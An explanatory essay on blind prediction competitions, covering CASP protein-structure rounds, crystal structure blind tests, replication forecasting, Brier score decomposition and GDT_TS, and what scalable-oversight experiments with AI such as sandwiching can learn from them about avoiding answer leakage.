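# Blind prediction competitions and replication markets, and what AI oversight experiments can borrow from them

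## Why predictions are locked in before the answer is known

Blind prediction tests people, methods and computer programs on questions whose answers are not yet available to them. Predictors commit to their predictions by a deadline, and the organisers later compare these with the results. Structural biologists have run the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in which teams predict the folded shapes of proteins, every two years since 1994. Chemists run blind tests on how molecules pack into crystals, and social scientists have let colleagues bet on whether published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study.

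Researchers who test human oversight of artificial intelligence face the problem these contests exist to solve. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a person who knows little about a subject can supervise an AI system that knows a lot about it. To score the person's verdicts, the experimenter needs correct answers that neither the person nor the AI already has. If the person can look the answer up, they are no longer a weak judge. If the AI has memorised it, the experiment measures how well the person extracts a stored fact, whereas safety researchers worry about cases where the AI has worked out something that nobody can yet confirm. Many ordinary benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, are weak on both counts because the key is often on the internet, where people can find it and developers collect text to train language models.

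A prediction is blind if the predictor submits a final version before they can learn the result. The ground truth is the result against which organisers score predictions, such as a protein structure from an experiment or the outcome of a repeated study. A target is one item to predict, such as a protein, a crystal or a published claim. Leakage is any route by which information about the result reaches a predictor before the deadline.

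Leakage can happen without cheating. *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line* describes a test of a forecasting method on past outbreaks, in which the researchers deleted all data after a chosen date. Even then, they could not use smoothed case counts, because each day's smoothed figure is calculated partly from the counts of later days.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" to mean supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. No model broadly exceeded human abilities when they wrote, so they adopted sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model with no help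 from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys, one of them from a benchmark that draws largely on practice exams, and acknowledged that this narrowed the conclusions they could draw. Experts are a better source of ground truth, but only while some human still knows more than the model.

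### Withheld results and future results

Predictors may not know a result because someone is withholding it or because nobody has it yet. CASP and the crystal tests mostly use withheld results, where a laboratory has determined or nearly determined a structure and delays publication until the predictions are in. In most forecasts of replications (new studies that test an earlier claim with new data), the replication is unfinished when the forecasters commit to their predictions.

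Withheld results are convenient because the organisers know that each target will have an answer, and they can score the predictions as soon as the deadline passes. But someone already knows the answer, and that person can mention it at a conference or put it in a database too early. The choice of questions can also give an answer away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who gets this question in a 2025 test, and knows that the examiner already has the answer, can deduce that it is no without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

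A result that does not exist yet cannot leak, so Paleka and colleagues regard asking a forecaster open questions, waiting for events to settle them, and then scoring the answers as the gold standard. The wait can last months or years, which makes the method impractical for comparing new AI models quickly. The protection against leaks also weakens as data come in, because a replication team that has tested half its participants has part of the answer and could reveal it.

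Forecasters can still guess a future result from the base rate, the share of all targets for which the event happens. Someone who knows that about 40% of claims in a field replicate can answer "40%" every time without knowing anything about the particular claim. Because this requires no leaked information, secrecy can't prevent it, and the scoring has to account for it.

### Why prediction is a harder test than explanation

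Someone who explains a known result can adjust the explanation until it fits. Philosophers call this accommodation and have argued for nearly two centuries over whether it supports a theory less than successful prediction does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the best-known modern example in this debate comes from Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the sequence and adds that the hundredth will land heads. Another writes down the same hundred outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people now hold the same theory, and the same evidence fits it, but almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method for predicting the coin.

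In a blind contest, a record of correct predictions is evidence that the predictor has independent grounds for them, such as a sound method or real knowledge. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the timing adds nothing in itself. Keynes reasoned that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that the support comes from those grounds. The organiser can accept this argument, because the contest is meant to detect those grounds.

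Overfitting is the more technical reason for preferring prediction. A model with enough adjustable parts will match the accidents in its data along with the pattern, and will then do badly on new cases. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting. In a harmless case from Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among the draws. The data support this conclusion well, even though it was drawn from them, because there was only one number to estimate. Modern prediction programs can have millions of adjustable numbers or more, so testing them on new targets is much more informative than testing them on familiar ones.

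Hindsight bias is the psychological reason to lock in predictions before the answer is known. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on a US patient-safety site, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments in 1975 in which people who learned how an event had turned out came to see that outcome as having been relatively inevitable. An expert who looks at a solved structure or a failed replication may sincerely believe that they would have predicted it. The evidence for the bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry on the original paper in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues (2021) with 890 participants, and two failures. In a second study, with 608 participants, Chen and colleagues repeated a related experiment from 1977 and found the bias, with a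 moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Blind prediction would still be useful if the bias proved small, because it also guards against overfitting by computer programs.

However, Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came after them, because a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep predictors separate from the people who produce the ground truth, as contests generally do.

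### Scoring a probability: the Brier score

A predicted protein shape needs a geometric measure. For an event that either happens or does not, such as a successful replication, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way, so anyone who says 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs a contest in predicting replications, uses that figure as its baseline. (Some tournaments use Glenn Brier's original version of 1950, which adds up the errors for both outcomes and so doubles every number.)

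Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. This holds only for the expected score, so a contestant who cares only about coming first may do better with bold bets. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring the answers this way.

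In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the formulas. All forecasts with the same stated probability form one group, and b is the base rate.

- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It measures how hard the set of targets is, and the forecaster has no influence on it.
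- Resolution is the average of (the event rate in the forecast's group − b)². It is high when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones.
- Calibration error is the average of (the stated probability − the event rate in its group)². It is zero when events to which the forecaster gives 80% happen 80% of the time.

A forecaster predicts whether each of ten claims will replicate. Five get a probability of 0.8, and four of those replicate. The other five get 0.2, and one replicates. Five of the ten replicate, so the base rate b is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The replication rates in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from b, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The stated probabilities match those rates, so calibration error is 0. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. Averaging the squared errors gives the same score, because eight are 0.04 and two are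 0.64, for a total of 1.6 over ten claims.

| Forecaster, same ten claims | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.8 for five and 0.2 for five | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 1 and 0 for the same two groups | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Overconfidence can worsen a score more than it does in the second row. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes a hypothetical forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of event and knows the true probability of five of them. For the sixth, which has a true probability of 0.55, the forecaster always gives a probability of 1. This adds 0.034 of calibration error, which outweighs the 0.029 gained from resolution, so the total score is slightly worse than the score for always forecasting the base rate.

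Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the base rate every time. This is the score to beat. A score of 0.16 is good when half the claims replicate, but when only a fifth do, predicting 0.2 every time also scores 0.16. In the first two rounds of the Center for Open Science's contest, 52% and 55% of the claims replicated, which puts uncertainty within 0.003 of 0.25, so 0.25 works well enough as a baseline there.

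Averages over mixed questions can mislead for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions looks better, with a score of about 0.1.

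Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecast is useful. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave to elect one of them pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. A second forecaster gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and everyone else 0.5%. The second forecast is less well calibrated but more useful, and it gets a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

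The base rate may also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert's note on Murphy's formula applies a related score for quantities to forecasts of European summer temperatures. Resolution was 0.079 kelvin when the reference was the long-run average, but only 0.043 when it was a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. For replications, the equivalent of that simple forecast would be a rule of thumb, such as trusting the larger studies.

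Resolution and calibration error need particular care in small contests. In 100 simulated contests of 250 forecasts each, Siegert found that the standard formulas overstated both by about a tenth. With ten targets, the overstatement is much larger. If each claim had an even chance of replicating and a forecaster sorted the ten claims at random into two groups of five, resolution would still average 0.025, over a quarter of the 0.09 in the worked example. The two overstatements cancel in the total, so the plain Brier score is safer when targets are few.

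## Protein structure rounds, 1994 to 2016: how CASP works

A predicted protein shape can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no forecast. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, or sequence, cheaply from genes, but finding the shape is slow and often fails. X-ray crystallographers have to grow a crystal of the protein first, and other laboratories use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or electron microscopes. Because the sequence specifies the shape, a good enough computer program should be able to predict the shape from the sequence.

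In the early 1990s several groups seemed close to predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Some simplified the physics of the protein chain until a computer could simulate it. Others used threading, in which a program lays a new sequence onto each known protein shape and scores the fit. But these methods performed much worse in real applications than the publications suggested. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suspect that some of the successes were "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. This need not involve dishonesty, because developers who adjust a program until it reproduces known structures may simply overfit it to them.

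John Moult of the University of Maryland and three colleagues organised the first CASP in 1994. In their account of it, *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995), they argued that the methods could be assessed objectively only if the predictors did not know the answers.

### The first round

The founders asked for structures that were nearly finished, or finished but not yet discussed in public, by emailing laboratories, making appeals at meetings and approaching personal contacts. They obtained information on 33 proteins. Some laboratories did not finish in time, and others made their structures public without giving the predictors enough notice. Teams submitted predictions for 24 of the proteins.

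The organisers sorted predictions into three types by how much known structures could help. Comparative modelling was for targets whose sequence clearly resembled that of a protein with a known structure. Related proteins fold in similar ways, so the predictor could use the known structure as a template and work out the differences. Threading was for targets that had no visible relative but might still share a fold with a known protein. Ab initio prediction made no direct use of known structures. CASP later merged the first two types into template-based modelling and called the rest free modelling.

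Between March and October 1994, thirty-five teams submitted 34 comparative models, 66 threading predictions and 29 ab initio structures. Three independent teams of assessors, one for each type, had a month to judge the entries before everyone met in December at Asilomar in California.

The founders, Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, were careful about what the results could show. They thought a method could not be judged on one example, and some teams had submitted only one. Teams could not tell how seriously the field would take the outcome, so some may have tried less hard than others. Almost all the leading groups in comparative modelling and threading took part, but four people whom the founders considered key to ab initio prediction did not. Two declined, and two agreed but never submitted anything. The founders left readers to draw their own conclusions. A voluntary contest can't measure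 the methods of people who stay away, and people with the most doubtful claims have the least reason to enter.

### One round from start to finish

The procedure has changed little since then. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the twelfth round, CASP12, which took place in 2016.

First, experimenters offer proteins whose structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. In 2016, 34 experimental groups supplied targets, and the organisers selected 82 structures. The experimenters gain little directly, so in its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP offers them co-authorship of papers in the journal issue that reports the results.

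From May to August the organisers release the sequences through a website. Predictors can enter as servers or as human groups. A server is a program that receives each sequence automatically and must return its predictions within three days, without human help. A human group can use any mixture of programs and expert judgement, and in 2016 it had up to three weeks. Each entrant may submit up to five predicted structures, which structural biologists call models, and labels the one it expects to be most accurate "model 1". Assessors give most weight to model 1, which limits the benefit of submitting five different guesses in the hope that one is accurate. The organisers issue a number for every accepted submission as a record that the group made that prediction for that target.

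Once the experimenters send in the coordinates of the real structures, the organisers' computers compare every model with them. Independent assessors then interpret the results, using CASP's standard measures and any they choose to add. They know the groups only by number. In October 2016 the assessors presented their findings to one another and to the organisers, and only then learned which group was which. The organisers invited the most successful groups, and those with the most promising new methods, to speak at a conference in December.

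Hiding the names matters because assessors judge some entries by eye. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, their report on the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) explain that numerical scores were good enough to shortlist free-modelling entries, but assessors had to look at the structures to rank them. An assessor who knew that a model came from a famous laboratory might judge it more favourably.

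### The rules against leaks

A target is useless once its structure is public. Most of CASP's rules exist to prevent this or to limit the damage when it happens.

- Experimenters have to keep the structure quiet until predictions for it close. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* for 2026 rule out preprints, pictures on web pages and abstracts, any of which could show predictors the fold.
- The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive where structural biologists deposit their results, delays the release of any structure that its depositor marks as a CASP target. Without the delay, an experimenter who deposited a structure promptly could publish the answer in the middle of the contest. The delay is currently eight weeks. In 2006 it was three weeks according to Moult and colleagues (2007) and four according to Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data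 analysis capabilities*.
- Prediction windows are short, which leaves less time for a structure to get out. In 2006 the organisers cut the usual window for human groups to about three weeks for this reason, and gave servers 48 hours. By 2026, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, human groups usually had two weeks and servers 72 hours.
- Some difficult targets in 2006 had two deadlines, because slow programs needed longer than three weeks. Predictors were to submit something by the first deadline and could replace it before the second. If information leaked in between, the assessors could use only the earlier models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that this happened once, with target T0295.
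- The organisers cancel a target if its structure comes out before predictions close. This was already the practice in 1996, when CASP's timetable for the second round provided for the withdrawal of structures as experimenters solved them.
- Assessors, who see the answers before the results are public, may not compete in the parts of the contest that they judge. CASP (2026) also tells participants not to contact them directly.

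CASP also has to exclude predictors who already know a structure, such as a colleague of the crystallographer, but its *Registration Instructions* for 2026 contain no clause about such predictors. CASP seems to rely mainly on the experimenters' discretion and the entrants' honesty. The instructions are stricter about multiple entries. A person may normally belong to only one human group and one server group, and a laboratory that wants to test two different methods has to ask first.

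A milder problem arose in the 2016 season, when a structure related to target T0916 became available. It could serve as a template, but some groups had already submitted their predictions, so the organisers released the same protein again as T0948 to give every group the chance to use it.

Even with these rules, CASP lost targets to leaks and delays in every round for which the organisers give details. In 2004, after the shorter windows and the PDB delay came in, they cancelled 11 targets because of leaks. The 2006 round lost nine of its 104 targets, by CASP's official count. Four had leaked, the assessors rejected three structures as too poor to serve as ground truth, and two structures never arrived. In 2016 the organisers cancelled 11 of the 82 proteins because the structures were not ready in time. In 2018 they cancelled eight of 75, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*, some for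 missing structures and some because information came out early. Anyone planning a similar contest can expect to lose roughly a tenth of the targets.

The reasons for losing targets vary with how far along the experiments are when predictions begin. In the early rounds many targets were unfinished, so nobody could leak their full structures, but some were never finished. By 2006 almost all targets came from structural genomics centres, large programmes that solved protein structures in bulk, and the biggest suppliers had solved theirs before the sequences went out. Few structures then failed to arrive, but somebody knew the answers throughout the prediction window. The American centres later closed, and Moult and colleagues (2018) write that CASP12 faced a potential crisis until individual laboratories made up the shortfall. This change probably contributed to 11 structures arriving too late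 in 2016.

### Scoring a shape: GDT_TS

The obvious way to compare a predicted shape with the real one is to lay one over the other and measure the distances between matching atoms. The root mean square deviation (RMSD) is the square root of the average squared distance. It is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

RMSD gives large errors too much weight because it squares them. Suppose a predictor places 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids perfectly, but the other ten, in a loose tail, are each 30 Å out of place. With the 90 lined up, the RMSD is √(0.1 × 30²), or about 9.5 Å. A worthless model with every amino acid 9.5 Å out of place would have the same RMSD.

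Assessors have therefore used the global distance test total score, GDT_TS, since the third round in 1998. It considers one atom in each amino acid, the alpha carbon, through which the protein's backbone runs. A program lays the model over the experimental structure in many different ways and finds the largest percentage of alpha carbons that it can bring within 1 Å of their true positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å. GDT_TS is the mean of the four percentages:

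GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60% of a model's amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5. If one way of overlaying the structures is best for all four distances, this amounts to giving each amino acid full credit within 1 Å, three quarters between 1 and 2 Å, half between 2 and 4 Å, a quarter between 4 and 8 Å, and none beyond 8 Å. The model with the loose tail scores at least 90.

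Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 means the model is largely random, so a predictor who knows nothing can expect about 20, not zero. Around 50, the chain broadly follows the right path, and around 70, the model is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the detail is right, and above 95, the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

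In 2006, assessors added a stricter version, GDT_HA, for easy targets, where many models score well. It uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 30% of the amino acids in the example were within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA would be 65.

On a single target, a lead of a point or two in GDT_TS may mean nothing. Proteins flex, so the experimental atom positions are uncertain, and *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* notes that the score comes without a confidence interval. Assessors can still test whether one group beats another over many targets.

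### What the first twelve rounds showed

The first round went badly. In their 1995 account, the founders wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions" and saw this as the main value of the exercise. The only reliably useful information was the structure of a related protein. Even then, predictors struggled to produce a model closer to the truth than the template they started from, because they often misaligned the two sequences. Attempts to improve models with physics seemed to make them worse.

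This gave CASP a baseline much like the rule of thumb that a forecaster of replications has to beat. A predictor could simply copy the closest known structure, so a method for template-based targets had to do better than that copy, and a method for targets without a template had to do better than random. The table shows both comparisons across the rounds, using the organisers' reports and the history by Lupas and colleagues.

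| Round | Entries | Targets with a template | Targets without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | 35 groups | Hard to improve on the template | Essentially random |
| CASP5 (2002) | 215 groups | No model more than 10% better than the best template | Good models for some small proteins |
| CASP6 (2004) | 228 groups | Four models more than 10% better | One model 1.5 Å from the experiment |
| CASP7 (2006) | 253 groups | Seven models more than 10% better | No detectable overall advance |
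| CASP11 (2014) | 207 methods | Slow progress | Accurate models of two fairly large proteins |
| CASP12 (2016) | 188 methods | Clear gains | Scores above 50 for half of the 32 targets longer than 100 amino acids |

Progress was limited in 1996. The *New York Times* headline was "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". From 1998 to 2002 the gains came mainly on targets of middling difficulty, because better search programs could find ever more distant relatives to use as templates. Free modelling also improved for small proteins. In fragment assembly, the technique behind much of this, a program builds a new protein out of short pieces of known structures. Rosetta, a program of this kind from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, predicted a 99-residue segment of a bacterial protein to within 6.4 Å in 1998. (A residue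 is one amino acid in a chain.)

By 2006 a typical template-based model of middling difficulty scored about twice as high on GDT_TS as one from 1994. Moult and colleagues (2007) admit that it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without CASP. Comparisons between rounds also often use the best score that any group achieved on each target, and the number of groups had risen from 35 to 253. With more attempts, the best score will usually be higher even if the methods are the same.

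#### Target T281 and the stall

Free modelling had its most striking early success in 2004, when Baker's group produced a model of target T281 with an RMSD of only 1.5 Å from the crystal structure. The model also reproduced some of the side-chain packing. Baker Lab's *High-resolution Protein Prediction* describes this as the first blind ab initio prediction close to atomic-level resolution. That description is the laboratory's own, but because the prediction was blind, nobody has to take the laboratory's word for its accuracy.

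T281 showed that such accuracy was possible, but not that anyone could achieve it regularly. In 2006 the organisers again saw some very impressive models of small proteins but no overall advance, and wrote that the template-free methods seemed to have stalled. They noted that each round had few free-modelling targets, which made small improvements hard to spot. Even so, the stall looks real, because it lasted too long for bad luck with targets to explain it. Lupas and colleagues conclude from curves drawn through the best score on each target that overall progress largely stopped after 2002 and did not resume until 2016. Some people in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

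Fragment assembly could produce good models of short chains, but hardly anyone scored above 50 on a chain of more than 100 residues.

#### Contacts from evolution

The next advance came from an idea researchers had been testing since the first rounds, that residues touching in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. If a mutation makes one residue in a touching pair larger, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation makes the other smaller. A researcher can line up the sequences of many related proteins, look for pairs of positions that change together, and infer that those residues are probably in contact. With enough contacts, a program can work out the fold.

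For years, predicting contacts from residues that change together worked badly. Programs examined one pair of positions at a time and could not distinguish residues that touch from those linked only indirectly. For example, if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Around 2010, researchers began to use direct coupling analysis, which considers all pairs at once and looks for the set of contacts that best explains all the correlations.

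In 2014 the new approach produced accurate models of two relatively large proteins without templates. By 2016 most groups had adopted it. CASP scores contact prediction by taking each program's most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein, and counting how many are right. Only pairs of residues at least 24 places apart in the chain count, because neighbours are close to each other anyway. The best group's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. For a protein of 200 residues, that is a rise from about 11 correct contacts out of 40 to about 19. Moult and colleagues (2018) call this the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance improving the accuracy of models.

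Some of the improvement came from data rather than theory, because the method needs many related sequences and genome sequencing was supplying them rapidly. The 5,095 sequences available for one CASP12 target, the most for any target in that round, allowed predictors to reach 100% precision on the most confident contacts, and one group's model of that target scored 80. CASP adjusts comparisons between rounds for target difficulty, but the organisers concede that the adjustment ignores the number of related sequences available. With more sequences available, an unchanged program would probably have scored higher in 2016 than in 2014.

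Template-based models also improved in 2016, after several slow rounds. Better matching of sequences to templates and better modelling of the parts that no template covered were more important than contact prediction. Contact prediction does not seem to have been the direct cause, since these models' scores did not depend on how many related sequences there were. On the hardest targets, the best models still scored only around 40 until 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered.

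The organisers kept contact prediction in the contest in 2006 despite seeing "little sign of progress", because some participants believed it would eventually succeed. As a result, CASP already had a test and earlier scores for comparison when the method began to work.

### People against automatic servers

CASP has compared experts with machines for longer than almost any other contest. In 2006, 207 human groups and 98 servers registered. The organisers reported that servers were approaching human groups in accuracy and that the gap had narrowed substantially over three rounds. They considered this important because there were too many known sequences for experts to model by hand. By 2016 one server was receiving about one modelling request a minute.

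The contest between servers and human groups is deliberately unequal. Servers work without seeing anyone else's predictions, while human groups have more time and computing and can see the servers' models before submitting their own. CASP's *Questions and Answers* for 2024 allows experts to use those models as starting points if they credit the original, and in 2006 most of them did. The comparison therefore measures what people add to the servers' output, which is little if human groups score no higher after weeks of work. If they do score higher, it is not clear how much of the difference comes from expert judgement, because *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* also lists longer computing time and knowledge of the server results as advantages.

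Human groups and servers may also face different targets. In 2008, at the predictors' request, the organisers began giving human groups a shorter list, because people could not pay proper attention to over a hundred proteins in a few months. The 2024 rules gave priority on that list to proteins unlike any known one. An average over all the servers' targets would then include many easier proteins, so a fair comparison must use only targets that both attempted.

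### Published claims and blind results

The founders started CASP partly because they distrusted the literature. Moult and colleagues (2007) write that peer review had not always done its job and that, with little objective testing, misleading claims reached print at a much higher rate than in most other disciplines. After seven rounds, they thought such claims were less common but far from gone. They give no count, and nobody ran the old methods on both their developers' chosen examples and blind targets, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown. The best evidence for a gap is the contrast between the confidence of the early 1990s and the results of the first round.

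Entrants can also present blind results favourably. *Successful protein fold recognition by optimal sequence threading* (1995) reports on one threading method in the first round. Assessors found 11 proteins that wholly or partly matched a known fold. The method's developers had made predictions for nine of them and got five right, which they described as a high level of success. The paper adds two more proteins for which the developers had found a partial match, both predicted correctly. The success rate is 45% if the two proteins they skipped count as failures, 56% for the nine they attempted, and 64% with their two additions. All of these predictions were blind, but the rate depends on which targets are counted, so an organiser should settle that before the results come in.

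CASP's anonymity policy discourages more serious distortion. Groups may ask to remain anonymous, but if they publish their CASP results elsewhere, CASP treats this as permission to reveal their identity, so that readers can check the claims against the official scores. CASP also names the top performers in each category whether or not they asked for anonymity.

The organisers acknowledge that CASP draws attention away from methods and towards results. In 2004 they gave a day of the conference to promising methods that had not yet done well. Few people thought it was a success, and one predictor complained that he did not come to CASP to hear about things that didn't work.

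## Crystal structure blind tests, 1999 to 2024

Chemists have run their own blind contest since 1999. Entrants receive a diagram of the bonds between a molecule's atoms and predict how copies of the molecule will pack together in a crystal. The organiser is the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which keeps the Cambridge Structural Database, a large archive of crystal structures.

CASP normally scores each protein prediction against one structure, but many small molecules can crystallise in several arrangements, called polymorphs. Polymorphs of a drug can dissolve differently, so a manufacturer needs to know which ones exist. If a more stable form turns up after production has started, it can change how much of the drug reaches the patient's bloodstream.

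### Why the right packing is hard to pick

A crystal consists of a small box of molecules, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. Predictors first work out which shapes the molecule can take as its parts rotate about its bonds. A program then generates a very large number of packings by varying the shape of the box and the positions of the molecules inside it. It adjusts each packing until small changes no longer lower the energy. The predictors then rank the packings by energy, because the one with the lowest energy should be the most stable, and others with similar energies may also form.

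The largest part of that energy is usually the lattice energy, which holds the molecules together in a perfect, motionless crystal. According to *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024), two polymorphs of a compound typically differ by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and almost always by less than 8. Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes about 350 kJ/mol. The quantum-mechanical calculations that most groups trust have an error of about 3 kJ/mol when comparing polymorphs. If the errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the calculation would correctly order two packings that differ by 1.5 kJ/mol about 69% of the time. A real search leaves many candidates this close together.

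Lattice energy also ignores heat. To compare polymorphs at a realistic temperature T, chemists estimate the difference in free energy:

ΔG = ΔE_latt + ΔF_vib − TΔS_conf + PΔV

E_latt is the lattice energy and F_vib is the contribution of the vibrating molecules. S_conf is the entropy of a disordered crystal, in which some of the molecules, or parts of them, sit in different positions from the rest. The last term is pressure times the difference in volume. These corrections are small, but they can reverse the order of stability. For one target in the seventh test, chemists at the agrochemical company Syngenta stirred two polymorphs together in water and methanol. Only Form B remained at 73 °C and below, but both forms remained at 80 °C, which suggests that Form A becomes more stable at about that temperature.

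Standard calculations also leave out how fast each crystal starts to form and grow, so the packing with the lowest energy may not appear in the laboratory.

### Guesses and matches

CCDC asks academic crystallographers and companies for structures that they have determined but not published, so these are withheld results, like most CASP targets. To judge how hard the targets for the seventh test should be, the organisers showed experienced entrants diagrams of molecules already in the database and asked how difficult they looked (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024, reporting on the first half of the test). The organisers then looked for similar unpublished structures, and showed the entrants none of the molecules they chose.

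Each predicted structure passes or fails, whereas CASP gives partial credit. In the first half of the seventh test, a program tried to overlay a cluster of 30 molecules from the predicted crystal on a cluster from the real one. The prediction passed if all 30 molecules could be overlaid, with tolerances of 35% on distances and 35 degrees on angles, and if the RMSD of the non-hydrogen atoms was below 1 Å. The organisers also compared the X-ray patterns that the two crystals would produce and checked every match by eye.

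Entrants could submit only three structures per compound in the first five tests, but 100 in the sixth and 1,500 in the seventh. Under the three-structure limit, a group might have generated the right structure and left it out. Some groups picked their final three partly by density, crystal shape or "chemical intuition". Success in those tests required both a good search and a good choice, while the 1,500-structure lists tested only the search, so success rates from the two periods are not comparable. Wrong candidates on the long lists also carried no penalty, so the score measures only how often a group includes the right structure.

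### The first six tests

The first test, in 1998 and 1999, had two small rigid molecules and a larger one with 28 atoms and two bonds that could rotate. It mainly exposed limits in the methods, many of which could handle only a single rigid molecule. In 2001, several groups predicted the structures of the two small rigid molecules, but nobody predicted the third, which had a freely rotating ring. In 2004 and 2005, 18 groups took part, and most again failed on the flexible molecule.

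After the third test, Bouke van Eijck, an entrant from Utrecht, compared the groups' lists for two of the small rigid molecules. Thorough searches would have produced largely the same lists, but most structures found by one method were missing from the others' lists, so most or all of the methods were overlooking plausible packings. An organiser can make this check without knowing the right answer, although agreement wouldn't prove that the groups were right.

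The breakthrough came in the fourth test, in 2007, when Marcus Neumann, Frank Leusen and John Kendrick predicted all four targets correctly with their first choice, according to both reports on the seventh test. The group ranked its candidates with DFT-D, which combines density functional theory, a way of calculating energy from the distribution of electrons, with a correction for the weak attraction between molecules that common versions of the theory miss. The method took by far the most computing time of any in the test, and the group could apply it to only a limited number of structures per molecule. When researchers later applied it to the first three tests, it gave the lowest energy to the observed structure for eight of the ten targets. Those structures were already public, so this was weaker evidence than the blind result, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation for the 2007 success.

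The fifth test, published in 2011, was the first to include a large, flexible molecule resembling a drug. Fifteen groups submitted structures, but the official report covers only 14, according to *OXtal* (2025), a paper on a newer prediction method. Hunnisett and colleagues credit this test with persuading the largest pharmaceutical companies to adopt crystal structure prediction.

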